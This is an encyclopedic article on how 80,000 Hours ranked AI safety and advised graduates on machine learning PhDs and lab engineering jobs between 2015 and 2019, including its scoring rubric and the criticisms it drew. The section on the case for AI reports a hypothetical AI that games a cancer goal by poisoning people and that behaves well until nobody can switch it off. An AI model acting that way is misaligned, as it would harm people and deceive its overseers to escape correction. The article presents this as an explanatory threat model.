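# Effective altruist career advice on machine learning PhDs and AI safety engineering, 2015 to 2019

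## Who gave the advice, and to whom

From about 2015 to 2019, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives free career advice, told graduates with strong mathematical or programming skills that research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) was among the best uses of their careers. It mainly recommended either taking a doctorate in machine learning, the branch of computing behind most recent progress in AI, or going straight into an engineering job at an AI laboratory. Many of these graduates had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. People disagreed about whether 80,000 Hours ranked AI too high among the world's problems, whether there were jobs for those who followed the advice, and whether work inside AI laboratories helped make AI safer.

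### The movement and the charity

Effective altruism grew out of a small group in Oxford. In 2009 the philosopher Toby Ord and his friends launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away 10 per cent of their income. Ord based his case on the quality-adjusted life year, a measure from health economics equal to one year of healthy life. Britain's National Health Service pays about £20,000 to gain one such year, and Ord argued that the best programmes might gain a thousand times as much health for the same money.

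Benjamin Todd, then a student at Oxford, heard the talk and signed the pledge about a week later. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, Todd described how he and the philosopher William MacAskill extended the argument from charities to jobs, reasoning that if some charities do a thousand times more good than others, presumably some careers do too. The two gave a talk on the subject in February 2011 to 20 or 25 people, perhaps six of whom changed careers because of it. That summer, some of the listeners joined MacAskill in starting an organisation called High Impact Careers. It became 80,000 Hours in the autumn, a name taken from the opening line of a paper in which MacAskill put the length of a career at about 70,000 hours. Todd asked a professor of poetry whether 70,000 or 80,000 sounded better, and the professor chose 80,000. The phrase "effective altruism" dates from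 the same year, when the group set up a parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours remained legally part of the Centre but ran itself for most purposes.

The new organisation first became famous for quite different advice, "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. MacAskill's paper argued for this, and in November 2011 the group offered the press a story about bankers who could do more good than doctors or charity workers. MacAskill was soon on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. Todd's half of the original talk had presented research, government and advocacy as possibly better options. He says that nobody remembered that half, and that people thought of 80,000 Hours as the earning-to-give organisation until 2015 or 2016. He now thinks the press campaign was probably a mistake.

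The public change of emphasis came in November 2015, when 80,000 Hours published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. A field has a talent gap when it lacks suitable people more than it lacks money. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, a post on the movement's online forum, gives the example of two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and has had to turn away good applicants. Only the first has a talent gap, and a graduate who could do the job helps it more by applying than by donating. AI safety became the best-known example of a field that 80,000 Hours said had a talent gap.

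### Readers, tools and ratings

According to its *Annual Review* for 2018, 80,000 Hours wrote for talented graduates aged 20 to 35 and hoped to move them into work on a short list of problems. Its website had 1.6 million unique visitors that year, but the staff cared most about a much smaller group they called "tier 1" applicants. A typical tier 1 applicant had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read the site's material on AI safety and wanted help getting into a suitable graduate programme.

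The organisation had four main tools. It published articles, both career reviews, which describe a job and who suits it, and problem profiles, which make the case for working on an issue. Its podcast of long interviews, many of them two or three hours, grew from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers during 2018. Its job board listed openings at organisations the staff recommended and drew 20,000 views a month by the end of that year. The staff thought the fourth tool, one-to-one advice (first called coaching and later advising), mattered most. They had found that their most promising readers almost never made a large career change without some personal contact.

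According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), applicants for coaching wrote out their plans and questions, then spent 30 to 60 minutes on a Skype call with an adviser, who helped them narrow their options and introduced them to specialists, employers or sources of funding. The staff had given workshops until February 2017, but stopped when they found that calls with a few well-chosen people produced more large changes per hour. The problem profile on AI contributed to this finding. It ended with an offer of help to anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, and it brought in one or two excellent candidates a month from about 3,000 views. In September 2017, which the staff considered a typical month, 162,640 people visited the site, 225 applied for coaching and 41 received it.

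Most of those 41 already knew of the movement. The staff mainly coached people who had some involvement in effective altruism, and recruits to technical AI safety were usually in their early or mid twenties, had a quantitative degree, and knew of effective altruism without being active in it. Such people might have heard the case for AI safety elsewhere, which limits what one can infer from their later career changes. 80,000 Hours also introduced people to the movement. In a survey of effective altruists, 25 per cent of those who became involved in 2018 said that they had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, compared with 9 per cent of those who became involved in 2016.

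Three terms from this system recur in the disputes. A *priority path* was a type of career that 80,000 Hours most wanted suitable readers to enter, and technical AI safety research was on the list from the start. A *plan change* was the organisation's unit of impact. Staff counted one when a person told them they had switched to a better plan because of 80,000 Hours, then rated it by size. Moving to another graduate programme or taking the Giving What We Can pledge might earn a rating of 0.1 or 1, while a *rated-10 plan change* typically meant that someone had successfully entered a priority path. Staff added ratings of 100 and 1000 around the end of 2017 because they had concluded that the old top category covered changes of very unequal value.

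The ratings were supposed to reflect only the difference that 80,000 Hours had made, which required a guess at the *counterfactual*, meaning what the person would have done without the advice. Staff reduced the value of some changes by 80 per cent or more for this reason, and of others by less than 20 per cent. Because nobody can observe a counterfactual, a rating relied on the account of a grateful client and the judgement of the organisation that had given the advice. Staff called the figures "highly imperfect proxies" and lowered a rating when they learned that someone had not followed through.

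A frequent reason for recommending a doctorate was *career capital*, meaning the skills, credentials and contacts that improve a person's later options. Todd said in the oral history that people tend to equate career capital with the most obvious credentials, such as finance jobs and PhDs, and that he had probably gained more of it by running a small charity.

### Money and staff

80,000 Hours estimated in December 2017 that it would spend $767,347 that year, slightly more than double its 2016 spending, as it hired staff, raised salaries and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. Spending reached $1.4 million in 2018, while the team grew from 9.3 to 12.6 full-time equivalents. It was still a small organization, having spent $3.2 million from 2011 to the end of 2018, only about $1 million of it before 2017.

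The early money came partly from people who had taken the early advice. One friend of the founders went to work at the trading firm Jane Street and paid for several staff members at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, later gave support. The important change came when Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that chooses its grants on effective altruist principles, began giving. By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours expected the foundation to provide between a third and a half of a $1.02 million fundraising target, and was looking for other donors to match that sum to avoid depending too heavily on one source. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (Karnofsky, 2019) listed "ongoing support" to 80,000 Hours among the foundation's major effective altruism grants of 2018.

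Open Philanthropy also gave money to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and was by then one of the main funders of that field. It was therefore helping to pay for both the advice and some of the places where the advice sent people, so its approval is weak independent evidence that the advice was right. This does not show that the foundation dictated the ranking, and 80,000 Hours was writing about careers in AI safety by 2015. The two groups drew on the same research and the same circle of people, and 80,000 Hours described its ambition as being "the Open Philanthropy of careers".

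### A very small field

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples or a score, instead of following steps written by a programmer. One such program learned to play Atari video games with only the score as feedback.

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid catastrophic harm. In 2014 two institutes did almost all of it, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and they spent $1.75 million between them, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The total rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put each institute's budget at about $1 million a year. It also recorded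 Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, which was to pass the money on to researchers.

Estimates of how many people worked on AI safety are rough. Robert Wiblin, the head of research at 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* later estimated about 50 full-time equivalents for 2015, but it credited each organisation with its current staff in every year since it was founded. A reader who had been around at the time guessed 30 at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The same analysis estimates that the field had about 1,100 people in 2025, including those in policy and other non-technical work.

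The number inside companies was smaller still. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had around one each. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* gives these figures, which rest partly on hearsay about hiring and leave out people in ordinary computer science whose work might have helped. The three laboratories that mattered most to the engineering route therefore had perhaps five or six safety researchers between them. With so few people, a single hire was noticeable, which made the field look attractive to anyone asking where one more person would count, but a few dozen ambitious readers could also outnumber the openings.

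Laboratories divided their technical staff into *research scientists*, who proposed and led research and usually had a PhD, and *research engineers*, who built and ran the machine learning experiments, often without one. Both could work on safety or on *capabilities research*, which makes AI systems more powerful. Safety and capabilities research were not always easy to tell apart.

### The advice in order of publication

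By December 2015, 80,000 Hours had a full review of careers in what it then called "AI risk research", and that month it published a summary, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*. The staff had interviewed academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. They counted forecasting and strategy as part of the field, with room for economists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists. For the technical work, they wanted people who could do well in a top-20 master's or doctoral programme in computer science or mathematics. Later material was more specific about how to enter the field. Most of the dates below come from the topic archive on the 80,000 Hours website.

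| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | Article on talent gaps |
| December 2015 | Summary of the career review on AI risk research |
| August 2016 | AI safety syllabus |
| June 2017 | Career review of machine learning PhDs |
| 2017 | First explicit list of priority paths |
| 16 March 2018 | Podcast interview with Jan Leike on becoming a safety researcher |
| August 2018 | Published pages on the priority paths |
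| 2 November 2018 | Podcast interview with the engineers Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler |
| November 2018 | Guide to machine learning engineering for AI safety |

During 2018 the staff also wrote half of a "key ideas" series, meant to replace the old career guide as the main introduction to their views. They worried that the guide was too basic and too breezy in tone for the readers they most wanted to reach.

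Several of these pieces came from outside the organisation. Leike (2016), a machine learning researcher who had joined DeepMind by 2017, wrote *AI safety syllabus*, a course of reading for people who wanted to do technical work. David Krueger, a doctoral student at the Montreal institute MILA, commented on the syllabus, and 80,000 Hours put people it had coached in touch with him. Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, wrote the 2018 engineering guide with the charity's staff. Krakovna (2016) published *Introductory resources on AI safety research*, a reading list for newcomers, in February 2016 on her own blog and on the site of the Future of Life Institute, which she had helped to found. Richard Batty, who wrote the PhD review, had closer ties to the charity. He attended the first Oxford talk in 2011, and Todd recalls that Batty went up to MacAskill afterwards and told him to start an organisation.

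## Why AI safety research was ranked among the best careers

The advice of these years started with the choice of which problem to work on. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours wrote that this choice may be the biggest single influence on how much good a career does. Its staff therefore ranked the world's problems before looking for jobs, and from 2016 AI was at the top of the ranking.

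AI safety had not always come first. 80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges* (2015) listed the causes with the most support among the charity's followers, starting with extreme global poverty. An undated early ranking, 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, scored causes out of five for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. Global catastrophic risks scored 4, 2 and 5, behind research on how to set priorities and the promotion of effective altruism, which both scored 5, 4 and 5. The staff warned readers not to make too much of the order. The 2016 ranking was more precise and had much larger gaps between causes. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a page in EA Concepts, an online reference work on effective altruism, it covered ten areas and rated the risks of AI over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last.

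80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* recounts that the organisation's staff started with global poverty, then noticed that factory farming affects around a trillion animals a year but receives about a thousandth as much funding as global health. They then considered people who have not yet been born. Staff who spoke to Ariel Conn for the *Huffington Post* reasoned that humanity could easily last another hundred generations, so only a small fraction of the people anyone could help are alive today. This led them to *existential risks*, events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin civilisation's prospects.

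### How the scoring worked

The staff wanted to estimate how much good one more person, or one more dollar, would do if devoted to a given problem. Nobody can measure this directly for most problems, so they split it into three ratios:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

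The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the quantity they wanted. The first ratio is *scale*, or how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. The second is *solvability*, also called tractability, or how much of the problem would go away if the resources doubled. The third is *neglectedness*. One extra person adds 1 per cent to the workforce of a field of 100, but only 0.01 per cent to that of a field of 10,000.

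Problems differ so much on these measures that the staff scored them logarithmically. Two extra points mean ten times as much, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Scores ran from 0 to 16 for scale, 0 to 12 for neglectedness and 0 to 8 for solvability. A problem scored 14 for scale if solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 per cent or save a billion years of healthy life each year. It scored 8 for neglectedness if the world spent $10 million a year on it or had about 100 people working on it full time, and 0 if the world spent $100 billion a year. It scored 8 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, and 4 if doubling would solve 1 per cent.

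Two further rules helped speculative problems. The staff counted a 10 per cent chance of solving an entire problem as equal to solving a tenth of it for certain. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* explains that they also counted only effort intended for the problem, because accidental contributions had proved impractical to measure. The billions that companies spent on making AI more capable therefore did not count as work on AI safety, even if some of that money also made systems more reliable. The staff argued that accidental progress would instead lower a problem's solvability score, since people with other aims would already have found some of the solutions.

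The method originated with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. Nothing in the formula favours AI, though Open Philanthropy and the Institute already worked on AI risks.

### The case for AI

Wiblin began his 2017 problem profile on AI with the fact that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent. He argued that if machines became more intelligent than people, the fate of humanity might depend on machines much as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. He pointed to a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. More than half of the 29 who answered thought there was a better than even chance that by 2050 machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Those with strong views on the subject were probably more likely to answer.

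The danger Wiblin described came from badly specified goals. In his example, a drug company gives an AI system the goal of reducing cancer rates. The system designs a compound that prevents cancer, and people all over the world start to take it. The system has also designed it to release a poison years later, which kills them before they are old enough to develop the disease, so cancer rates fall to zero. Wiblin did not expect that people could switch such a system off, because a sufficiently intelligent one would behave well until nobody could stop it. Researchers did not know how to give a machine instructions that captured what people really wanted. He called this the control problem, or value alignment problem.

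He thought the problem was soluble and that few people were working on it. By his estimate, the world would spend $9 million on AI safety in 2017, while it was spending over 100 times as much on speeding up AI and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. Because the field was so young, the easiest discoveries were still available.

Wiblin also named people who disagreed. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake people gradually, without any single actor becoming especially powerful. Neil Lawrence, an academic in machine learning, doubted that anyone could make meaningful predictions so far ahead. Holden Karnofsky, later the head of Open Philanthropy's work in this area, had argued in 2012 that engineers could build AI systems as passive tools, though he had since changed his mind. Others thought it was too early to do useful research, since future AI might work quite differently.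 Wiblin replied that surveys gave perhaps a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and that a solution might need several insights that could only come one after another. He compared acting without agreement among experts to buying fire insurance without being certain that your house will burn down.

The insurance comparison is fair up to a point, but insurance is only worth buying if the chance of fire is not negligible and the policy pays out. To estimate both, Wiblin relied on a fairly small circle. His named interviewees included Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the argument famous; the head of MIRI; a major donor; and a man whose full-time job was finding researchers and funding for the field. They knew the subject well, but they had also all committed their careers or money to it. 80,000 Hours graded its own investigation as "medium-depth".

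### AI against global health

The profile gave AI 15 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 27 out of 36. The best comparison is with the problem that came last in 2016. 80,000 Hours' *Global health* has no numerical scores, but it contains the facts needed to work them out with the same rubric.

| Factor | Risks from AI | Points | Health in poor countries | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
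| Scale | 1 to 10 per cent risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years | 15 | 200 to 500 million years of healthy life lost each year | 13 |
| Neglectedness | $10 million a year | 8 | $300 billion a year | 0 |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort removes about 1 per cent of the risk | 4 | "Highly tractable" | 6 to 8 |
| Total | | 27 | | 19 to 21 |

The profile estimates that most of the global health treatments it discusses cost under $1,000 per extra year of healthy life. If that price held, another $300 billion a year would buy at least 300 million healthy years, about as many as ill health now takes away, and global health would get the full 8 points for solvability. The price would certainly rise once the easiest patients had received treatment, so a score of 6, for solving a tenth of the problem, is more cautious.

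AI leads health by six to eight points, which makes it 1,000 to 10,000 times more effective to work on. Most of the lead comes from neglectedness, where AI gains eight points because health receives 30,000 times as much money.

The scores also imply how much one more person would achieve. Doubling the field in 2017 meant adding roughly 100 people, who would together remove 1 per cent of a risk of about 3 per cent, or 0.03 percentage points. Each person would therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe by about three in a million. By the same conversion, one more person working on global health would save around 30 to 300 years of healthy life each year, or roughly half a life to six lives. The staff called such conversions "extremely approximate" and preferred to use the scores only for comparing problems. Even then they trusted a comparison only when the gap was four points or more, and they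 did not believe that any problem was really 10,000 times better than another. A very high score might be a mistake, and work on apparently unimportant problems sometimes turns out to be useful.

### What a reader has to accept

The rubric adds the points together, so the table below changes one assumption at a time to show how much each contributes. The figures are calculated from the rubric, and 80,000 Hours did not publish them.

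| Assumption | AI's total | Lead if health scores 21 | Lead if health scores 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 27 | 6 | 8 |
| The risk is 0.1 per cent | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| Only people alive today count | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| Doubling the effort removes 0.01 per cent of the risk | 23 | 2 | 4 |
| The reader is exceptionally suited to global health and unsuited to AI | 27 | 2 | 4 |

The third row may be surprising, since the staff usually justified their choice by pointing to future generations. A 3 per cent chance of killing 7.5 billion people amounts to 225 million expected deaths, or just over two million a year for a century. 80,000 Hours counted each life as 50 healthy years, so this is about 110 million healthy years lost annually, which scores 12 for scale. AI still ranks ahead. A reader who ignores future people can therefore accept the ranking if the risk is roughly 1 to 10 per cent. At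 a risk of 0.1 per cent, the lead falls to between zero and two points, which the staff would have called too close to judge.

The last row comes from the staff's own rule on *personal fit*, or how likely someone is to excel in a field. Personal fit could add as many as four points, because the staff thought the best performers in a field often had 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. So an excellent public health worker with no aptitude for mathematics had little reason to move into AI safety, even if every other assumption was right.

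The method makes two more assumptions that are not in the table. The first is that each new recruit to a field is less useful than the last. The staff thought this was normally true, but conceded that returns might increase at very small scales, and AI safety had fewer than 100 people. The second is that other people neglect a problem for bad reasons. If most computer scientists ignored AI safety because they had looked into it and thought nothing useful could yet be done, its neglect would count against working on it. The staff accepted this in principle, but they thought society was far from efficient at doing good.

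### From a problem to a job

80,000 Hours drew up its first explicit list of priority career paths in 2017. It based the list on a survey of leaders in the effective altruism community, its own analysis of what the top problems lacked, and an assessment of which paths its staff could most easily help people enter. According to its December 2017 review, the list included several paths that the staff had previously given less attention, such as AI policy, AI strategy, specializing in China, and research on biological risks.

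Technical safety research met all three tests. Wiblin believed that the field lacked researchers more than money, a claim others disputed, and that anyone who might be able to do the research should consider it very seriously. 80,000 Hours already had a syllabus, a few mentors and a steady supply of applicants with quantitative degrees. Much like the 2015 career review, the profile used a top-20 doctoral programme as its test of ability, but it did not insist on a background in computer science. People with different talents could consider strategy and policy research, or management and support jobs at AI research organisations. Wiblin was more cautious about policy, where he thought newcomers could easily do harm, for instance by encouraging governments to race one another.

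As the third test shows, 80,000 Hours chose priority paths by how many people could follow them as well as by how much good a person could do in them. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a later forum discussion, a staff member explained that the organisation moved careers down the list if hardly anyone could follow them, giving the US presidency as an extreme example. AI safety research was demanding, but a few hundred 80,000 Hours readers could reasonably attempt it.

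Staff at 80,000 Hours considered its August 2018 pages on problem areas and priority paths to be its most important advice. In its 2018 review, the organisation said it was concentrating on five areas: AI, biological risks, global priorities research, building the effective altruism movement, and improving institutions' decisions. Extreme poverty, which had headed the list in April 2015, was not among them. The organisation gave technical AI safety research, AI policy and global priorities research as examples of the paths it most wanted people to enter.

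The staff spent about 5 per cent of their time on research in 2017 and said they drew heavily on the work of others in the movement when deciding which problems to recommend. This was a sensible division of labour for a team of eight, but it meant that the survey of leaders and the staff's own analysis were not really separate judgements.

### The reversal on career capital

The priority paths did not fit well with advice that 80,000 Hours was still giving elsewhere. Its career guide urged readers to build career capital early, and its career ranking put consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top. Some of its most committed readers had gone into consulting, software engineering or start-ups. In the 2017 review, the staff listed this among their mistakes. They now thought that such jobs were rarely the best start for people who wanted to work on the top problems, and that most of them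 should enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school.

The review gave three reasons. First, consulting builds flexible career capital, which is useful in many jobs, but someone who already knows which problem to work on gains more from narrow career capital, such as research experience and contacts in that field. Second, many jobs on the priority list provided narrow career capital while also doing good immediately. Third, the staff had come to think that the most pressing fields needed people soon, so that a researcher who joined that year was worth considerably more than the same researcher five years later. The new advice for a mathematics graduate interested in AI safety was to apply for a doctorate right away instead of working in consulting first.

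The staff accepted part of the blame. They had emphasised flexibility too much, and although they had changed the ranking, the website's career quiz still rated consulting and entrepreneurship highly. They had run into the same difficulty with earning to give, and they thought some misunderstanding was unavoidable when presenting complicated ideas to a mass audience.

They still gave some weight to flexibility. Elsewhere in the same review, they worried that they might be pushing people towards overly competitive careers, such as AI safety research, and that some would burn out or become disillusioned. One safeguard was to encourage people to acquire some flexible career capital as a back-up. They suggested that a master's degree in machine learning was a good test of whether someone was suited to safety research, and that it left the person well placed if they were not. This was sound advice,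 but readers had to notice both passages to get it.

### Was AI ranked too high?

Some readers could not see how the published scores led to the published order. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a post on the movement's forum, OmariZi asked why problems with similar ratings received such different recommendations, and guessed that the reason was an unstated judgement about long-term value. 80,000 Hours replied that the ranking was partly "an overall judgement call". In the later discussion about transparency, staff explained that they surveyed colleagues and advisers, and then one person made the decision. They regarded the articles as the place for detailed reasoning.

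The organisation warned that different assumptions could greatly alter a result, so its staff combined the scores with other evidence. They also admitted in the *Framework* article that their exchange rates between extinction risk, income and health reflected judgements they had not fully explained. Critics had good reason to be frustrated, since the scores looked like the basis of the ranking but were only part of it.

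Other critics questioned the numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, an essay for a student effective altruism group at Harvard, Sadoff objected that 80,000 Hours had not explained where its risk of 1 to 10 per cent came from. She also argued that the money spent on developing AI is no guide to the cost of making it safe, and that AI's low score for solvability undermined its ranking. The first objection is the most serious, because the whole score for scale depends on that range. The profile's estimate also refers to a "serious catastrophe", while the rubric is about extinction. Her point about solvability is weaker. The method already penalises AI for being difficult, and AI still comes first because of its other scores. She could instead have attacked the 1 per cent figure, for which nobody had any direct evidence.

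Even people close to the field disagreed about the order. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, praised the ranking in his blog post *Best problems to work on?* and gave his own. He wanted more work on how societies gather information and make decisions, and on ageing, which kills 100,000 people a day. Among existential risks he placed nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third. He added that AI might still be first for specialist groups such as his own, which could do something about its neglect while others worked out how much attention it deserved. He also thought ageing had become much more tractable in the previous 20 years, whereas 80,000 Hours used it as an example of a huge and neglected problem that many scientists believed was very hard to solve.

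A related complaint is that the ranking drew people away from other useful work. The 2018 review gives the example of Cullen, a Harvard law student who had been choosing between a corporate law job, with much of the salary going to charity, and legal work on prisons or the environment. After talking to an adviser in 2017, Cullen moved into AI policy, and both Cullen and the staff thought this would probably not have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours counted the change as a success, but someone who thinks AI was ranked too high would see it as a loss to prison reform. The organisation's ratings cannot settle the disagreement, because the staff gave high ratings to people who entered the priority paths. By their own account, all the plan changes rated 100, and most of those rated 10, concerned global catastrophic risks or "meta" areas, such as building the movement, that were meant to help with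 every problem.

The staff did not think everybody should work on the top problem. In their "portfolio approach", a large group spreads out over several problems, and each person considers where they have an advantage over the others. The staff also invited readers with different values to define scale differently and work out their own ranking. But they had noticed that people gave too much weight to the specific careers on the list and too little to personal fit or to options of their own.

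Their 2017 review acknowledged criticism that they focused on too few careers and causes, which might put some people off effective altruism altogether. Being turned down for coaching also put people off. The community was disproportionately white and male, and the staff even more so. All three full-time core staff in 2014 were white men, as were all seven in 2017, despite three years of stated concern about diversity. The nine freelancers were more mixed, and about half were women. The staff promised to make it a top priority to hire at least one person from an under-represented group in 2018, and they were already writing more about fields with many women, including nursing, psychology research and policy.

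The movement's agreement about AI is weaker evidence for the argument than it might seem, because people who found the argument unconvincing or the culture unwelcoming were less likely to stay and say so. This does not show that AI was the wrong choice.

### The ranking since 2018

80,000 Hours became more worried about AI over the following years. In its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, published in August 2022, it estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10 per cent, the top of the old range. Spending on the problem had reached about $50 million in 2020. On the old rubric, the higher risk adds one point for scale and the extra money subtracts about one and a half for neglectedness, so the total would have barely changed. The case for AI had come to depend more on the size of the danger and less on the shortage of people working on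 it.

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) put factory farming among the top problems and moved climate change to a lower category, alongside global health. The staff ranked factory farming roughly level with smaller existential risks such as nuclear weapons. They still thought it less pressing than AI, because they found it plausible that AI had a single-digit or even double-digit percentage chance of causing a catastrophe this century.

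In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. In June it revised its list of problems to reflect the possibility that AGI might arrive soon. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added the use of AI to seize power near the top of the list, together with several new profiles of problems that advanced AI might create or worsen. It also removed the "meta" problems, including building effective altruism, which had been one of only three areas the charity recommended without qualification in 2016. The staff kept the articles online and said these topics were still very important, but that listing them beside problems such as AI had confused readers.

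The decision by 80,000 Hours to base its future work on the case for AI makes the old objection about narrowness harder to answer. In 2016, a reader who doubted that case could find nine other areas scored by the same method and take a quiz to see how the order changed under different assumptions. In 2025, the older material was still available, but the organisation's future work rested on the assumption such a reader rejected. Supporters of the change can reply that events have moved towards the staff's view. In the current edition of its career guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI under control and in line with human intentions. That is at least ten times Wiblin's figure for 2017 and would lower the neglectedness score by two points, which still leaves AI well ahead of global health for anyone who accepts the rest of the argument.

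## The advice to take a machine learning PhD

In December 2015, 80,000 Hours told people who wanted to work on AI risk that a PhD was a natural next step, but that they could sometimes skip it. The advice soon became firmer. Leike wrote in his August 2016 syllabus that a doctorate was "usually a prerequisite" for a research job, and on 19 June 2017 the charity published a full career review of the degree. Batty (2017) argued in *Machine Learning PhDs* that it was one of the best doctorates for people with a quantitative background who wanted to do good, even if they had not studied computer science.

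80,000 Hours has edited *Machine Learning PhDs* since then, and the current version contains text from several years, though most of it looks original. The pay figures are dated June 2017, and many footnotes link to copies of web pages that date from that month or earlier. A passage about two people who left their PhDs and soon found good engineering jobs must be later, because the charity published its interview with them in November 2018. A link to a podcast with Chris Olah, a researcher who never finished an undergraduate degree, also looks like an addition.

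The staff labelled the review a "shallow investigation", a lower grade than they gave their profile of AI risk. They got most of their information from conversations with people who had done or were doing the degree, including research scientists at DeepMind, the co-founder of a robotics start-up and students at leading departments. They also relied heavily on one online guide to computer science PhDs by a professor at a top department. These people knew what admissions committees wanted, and the advice on getting in is detailed and practical. They were a worse sample for judging whether the degree was worth taking, and the review mentioned nobody who had dropped out until the staff added the two engineers.

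### Five reasons for the degree

The first reason was that machine learning might be the most important technology of the next decade. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, with moves that surprised experts. It used *deep learning*, a kind of machine learning loosely inspired by the brain's network structure. Few people had machine learning skills, and 80,000 Hours reported that companies buying AI start-ups mainly for their teams paid a median of $2.5 million per employee. (The source in the footnote gives $2.4 million, from 11 deals.) That money went to the start-ups' owners, so the prices are evidence that the skills were scarce but a poor guide to what a graduate could earn.

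Given the charity's ranking of problems, one reason to take the PhD was that the field of AI safety needed people with this training. Batty's review divided the work into technical research and policy, and the staff thought one or the other would be the best option for most people with the degree. The exceptions were people who already had significant experience in another high-priority area or who disagreed with the ranking.

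Readers who disagreed could still apply machine learning to other problems. The main example was sepsis, which accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of hospital deaths in the United States. Scientists at Johns Hopkins University had developed a system that identified patients at risk of septic shock hours before standard screening did. The review also mentioned predicting dengue outbreaks, using satellite images to find villages that should receive cash transfers, and choosing plant proteins for meat substitutes. It later cautioned that many of the data problems companies and charities face need only simpler statistics.

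The fourth reason was money. The review gave these figures for the total yearly pay of machine learning engineers, from the salary website Paysa:

| Percentile | Total pay |
|---|---|
| 90th | $240,000 |
| 75th | $192,000 |
| 50th (median) | $150,000 |
| 25th | $117,000 |

Because the salary figures included engineers with only a bachelor's or master's degree, the staff expected people with doctorates to earn towards the top of the range. Someone on such a salary could earn to give, but the staff recommended this only as a temporary or back-up option. They thought using the skills directly would usually do more good than donating the pay.

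Finally, the work was interesting, and students had a lot of freedom to choose what to work on and when. The review also lists this freedom as a downside, since some students find it hard to cope with.

### What applicants needed

Applicants needed strong quantitative skills, usually from a degree such as mathematics, computer science, engineering or physics. They also needed at least some probability and statistics, multivariable calculus and linear algebra. The staff's interviewees said that admission otherwise depended almost entirely on applicants showing they could do good research.

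The best way for applicants to show they could do research was to have already done some. 80,000 Hours advised undergraduates to work with an academic at their university or find a summer research post, and to aim for one or two publications by the end of their last degree before the PhD. A completed but unpublished paper still counted for a lot. The staff thought students should delay graduating until they had a paper. Applicants also needed letters from researchers the selectors knew, and the letters had to describe research potential, since good marks in class were not enough. Unless they planned purely theoretical work, they had to show that they could program.

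Grades mattered less, though American applicants needed a grade-point average of about 3.6 out of 4. Raising it further helped less than doing more research. British applicants needed a first or a high upper second. On the GRE, the standardised test that many American graduate schools used, the review suggested aiming for about 165 out of 170 in the quantitative section and for the top tenth of candidates overall. The staff described these as rough targets, not cut-offs.

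Universities in Britain and the rest of Europe often required a master's degree before a PhD, while those in the United States, Canada and Australia often did not. The staff preferred two-year master's courses because they left more time for research.

The advice was demanding, and it left some ordinary applicants unsure of their chances. In *Career advice*, a post on the effective altruism forum, a master's student in Germany wrote that articles by 80,000 Hours were the main reason for choosing a machine learning PhD, with AI safety as the goal and earning to give as the back-up. The student's university ranked between 126th and 150th in the world for computer science, while 80,000 Hours' material seemed to assume that readers were aiming for the top five. The student could not tell whether good grades would be enough elsewhere or whether a publication was essential, and had decided not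 to ask for individual advice to avoid taking someone else's place.

The review answered part of this. It told applicants to look at the research group before the university, especially at whether the group regularly published at the best machine learning conferences. It also put great weight on the adviser. A famous professor might have money and contacts but no time, so a less well-known one who gave more help could be the better choice. Students should ask an adviser's current students whether they were happy, and check that the adviser had funding and was not about to move. If an adviser left, the result could be "catastrophic", because the student might not find another with the right expertise. But the review did not estimate anyone's chances of admission at any level, which the German student most needed to know.

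### Testing whether research suits you

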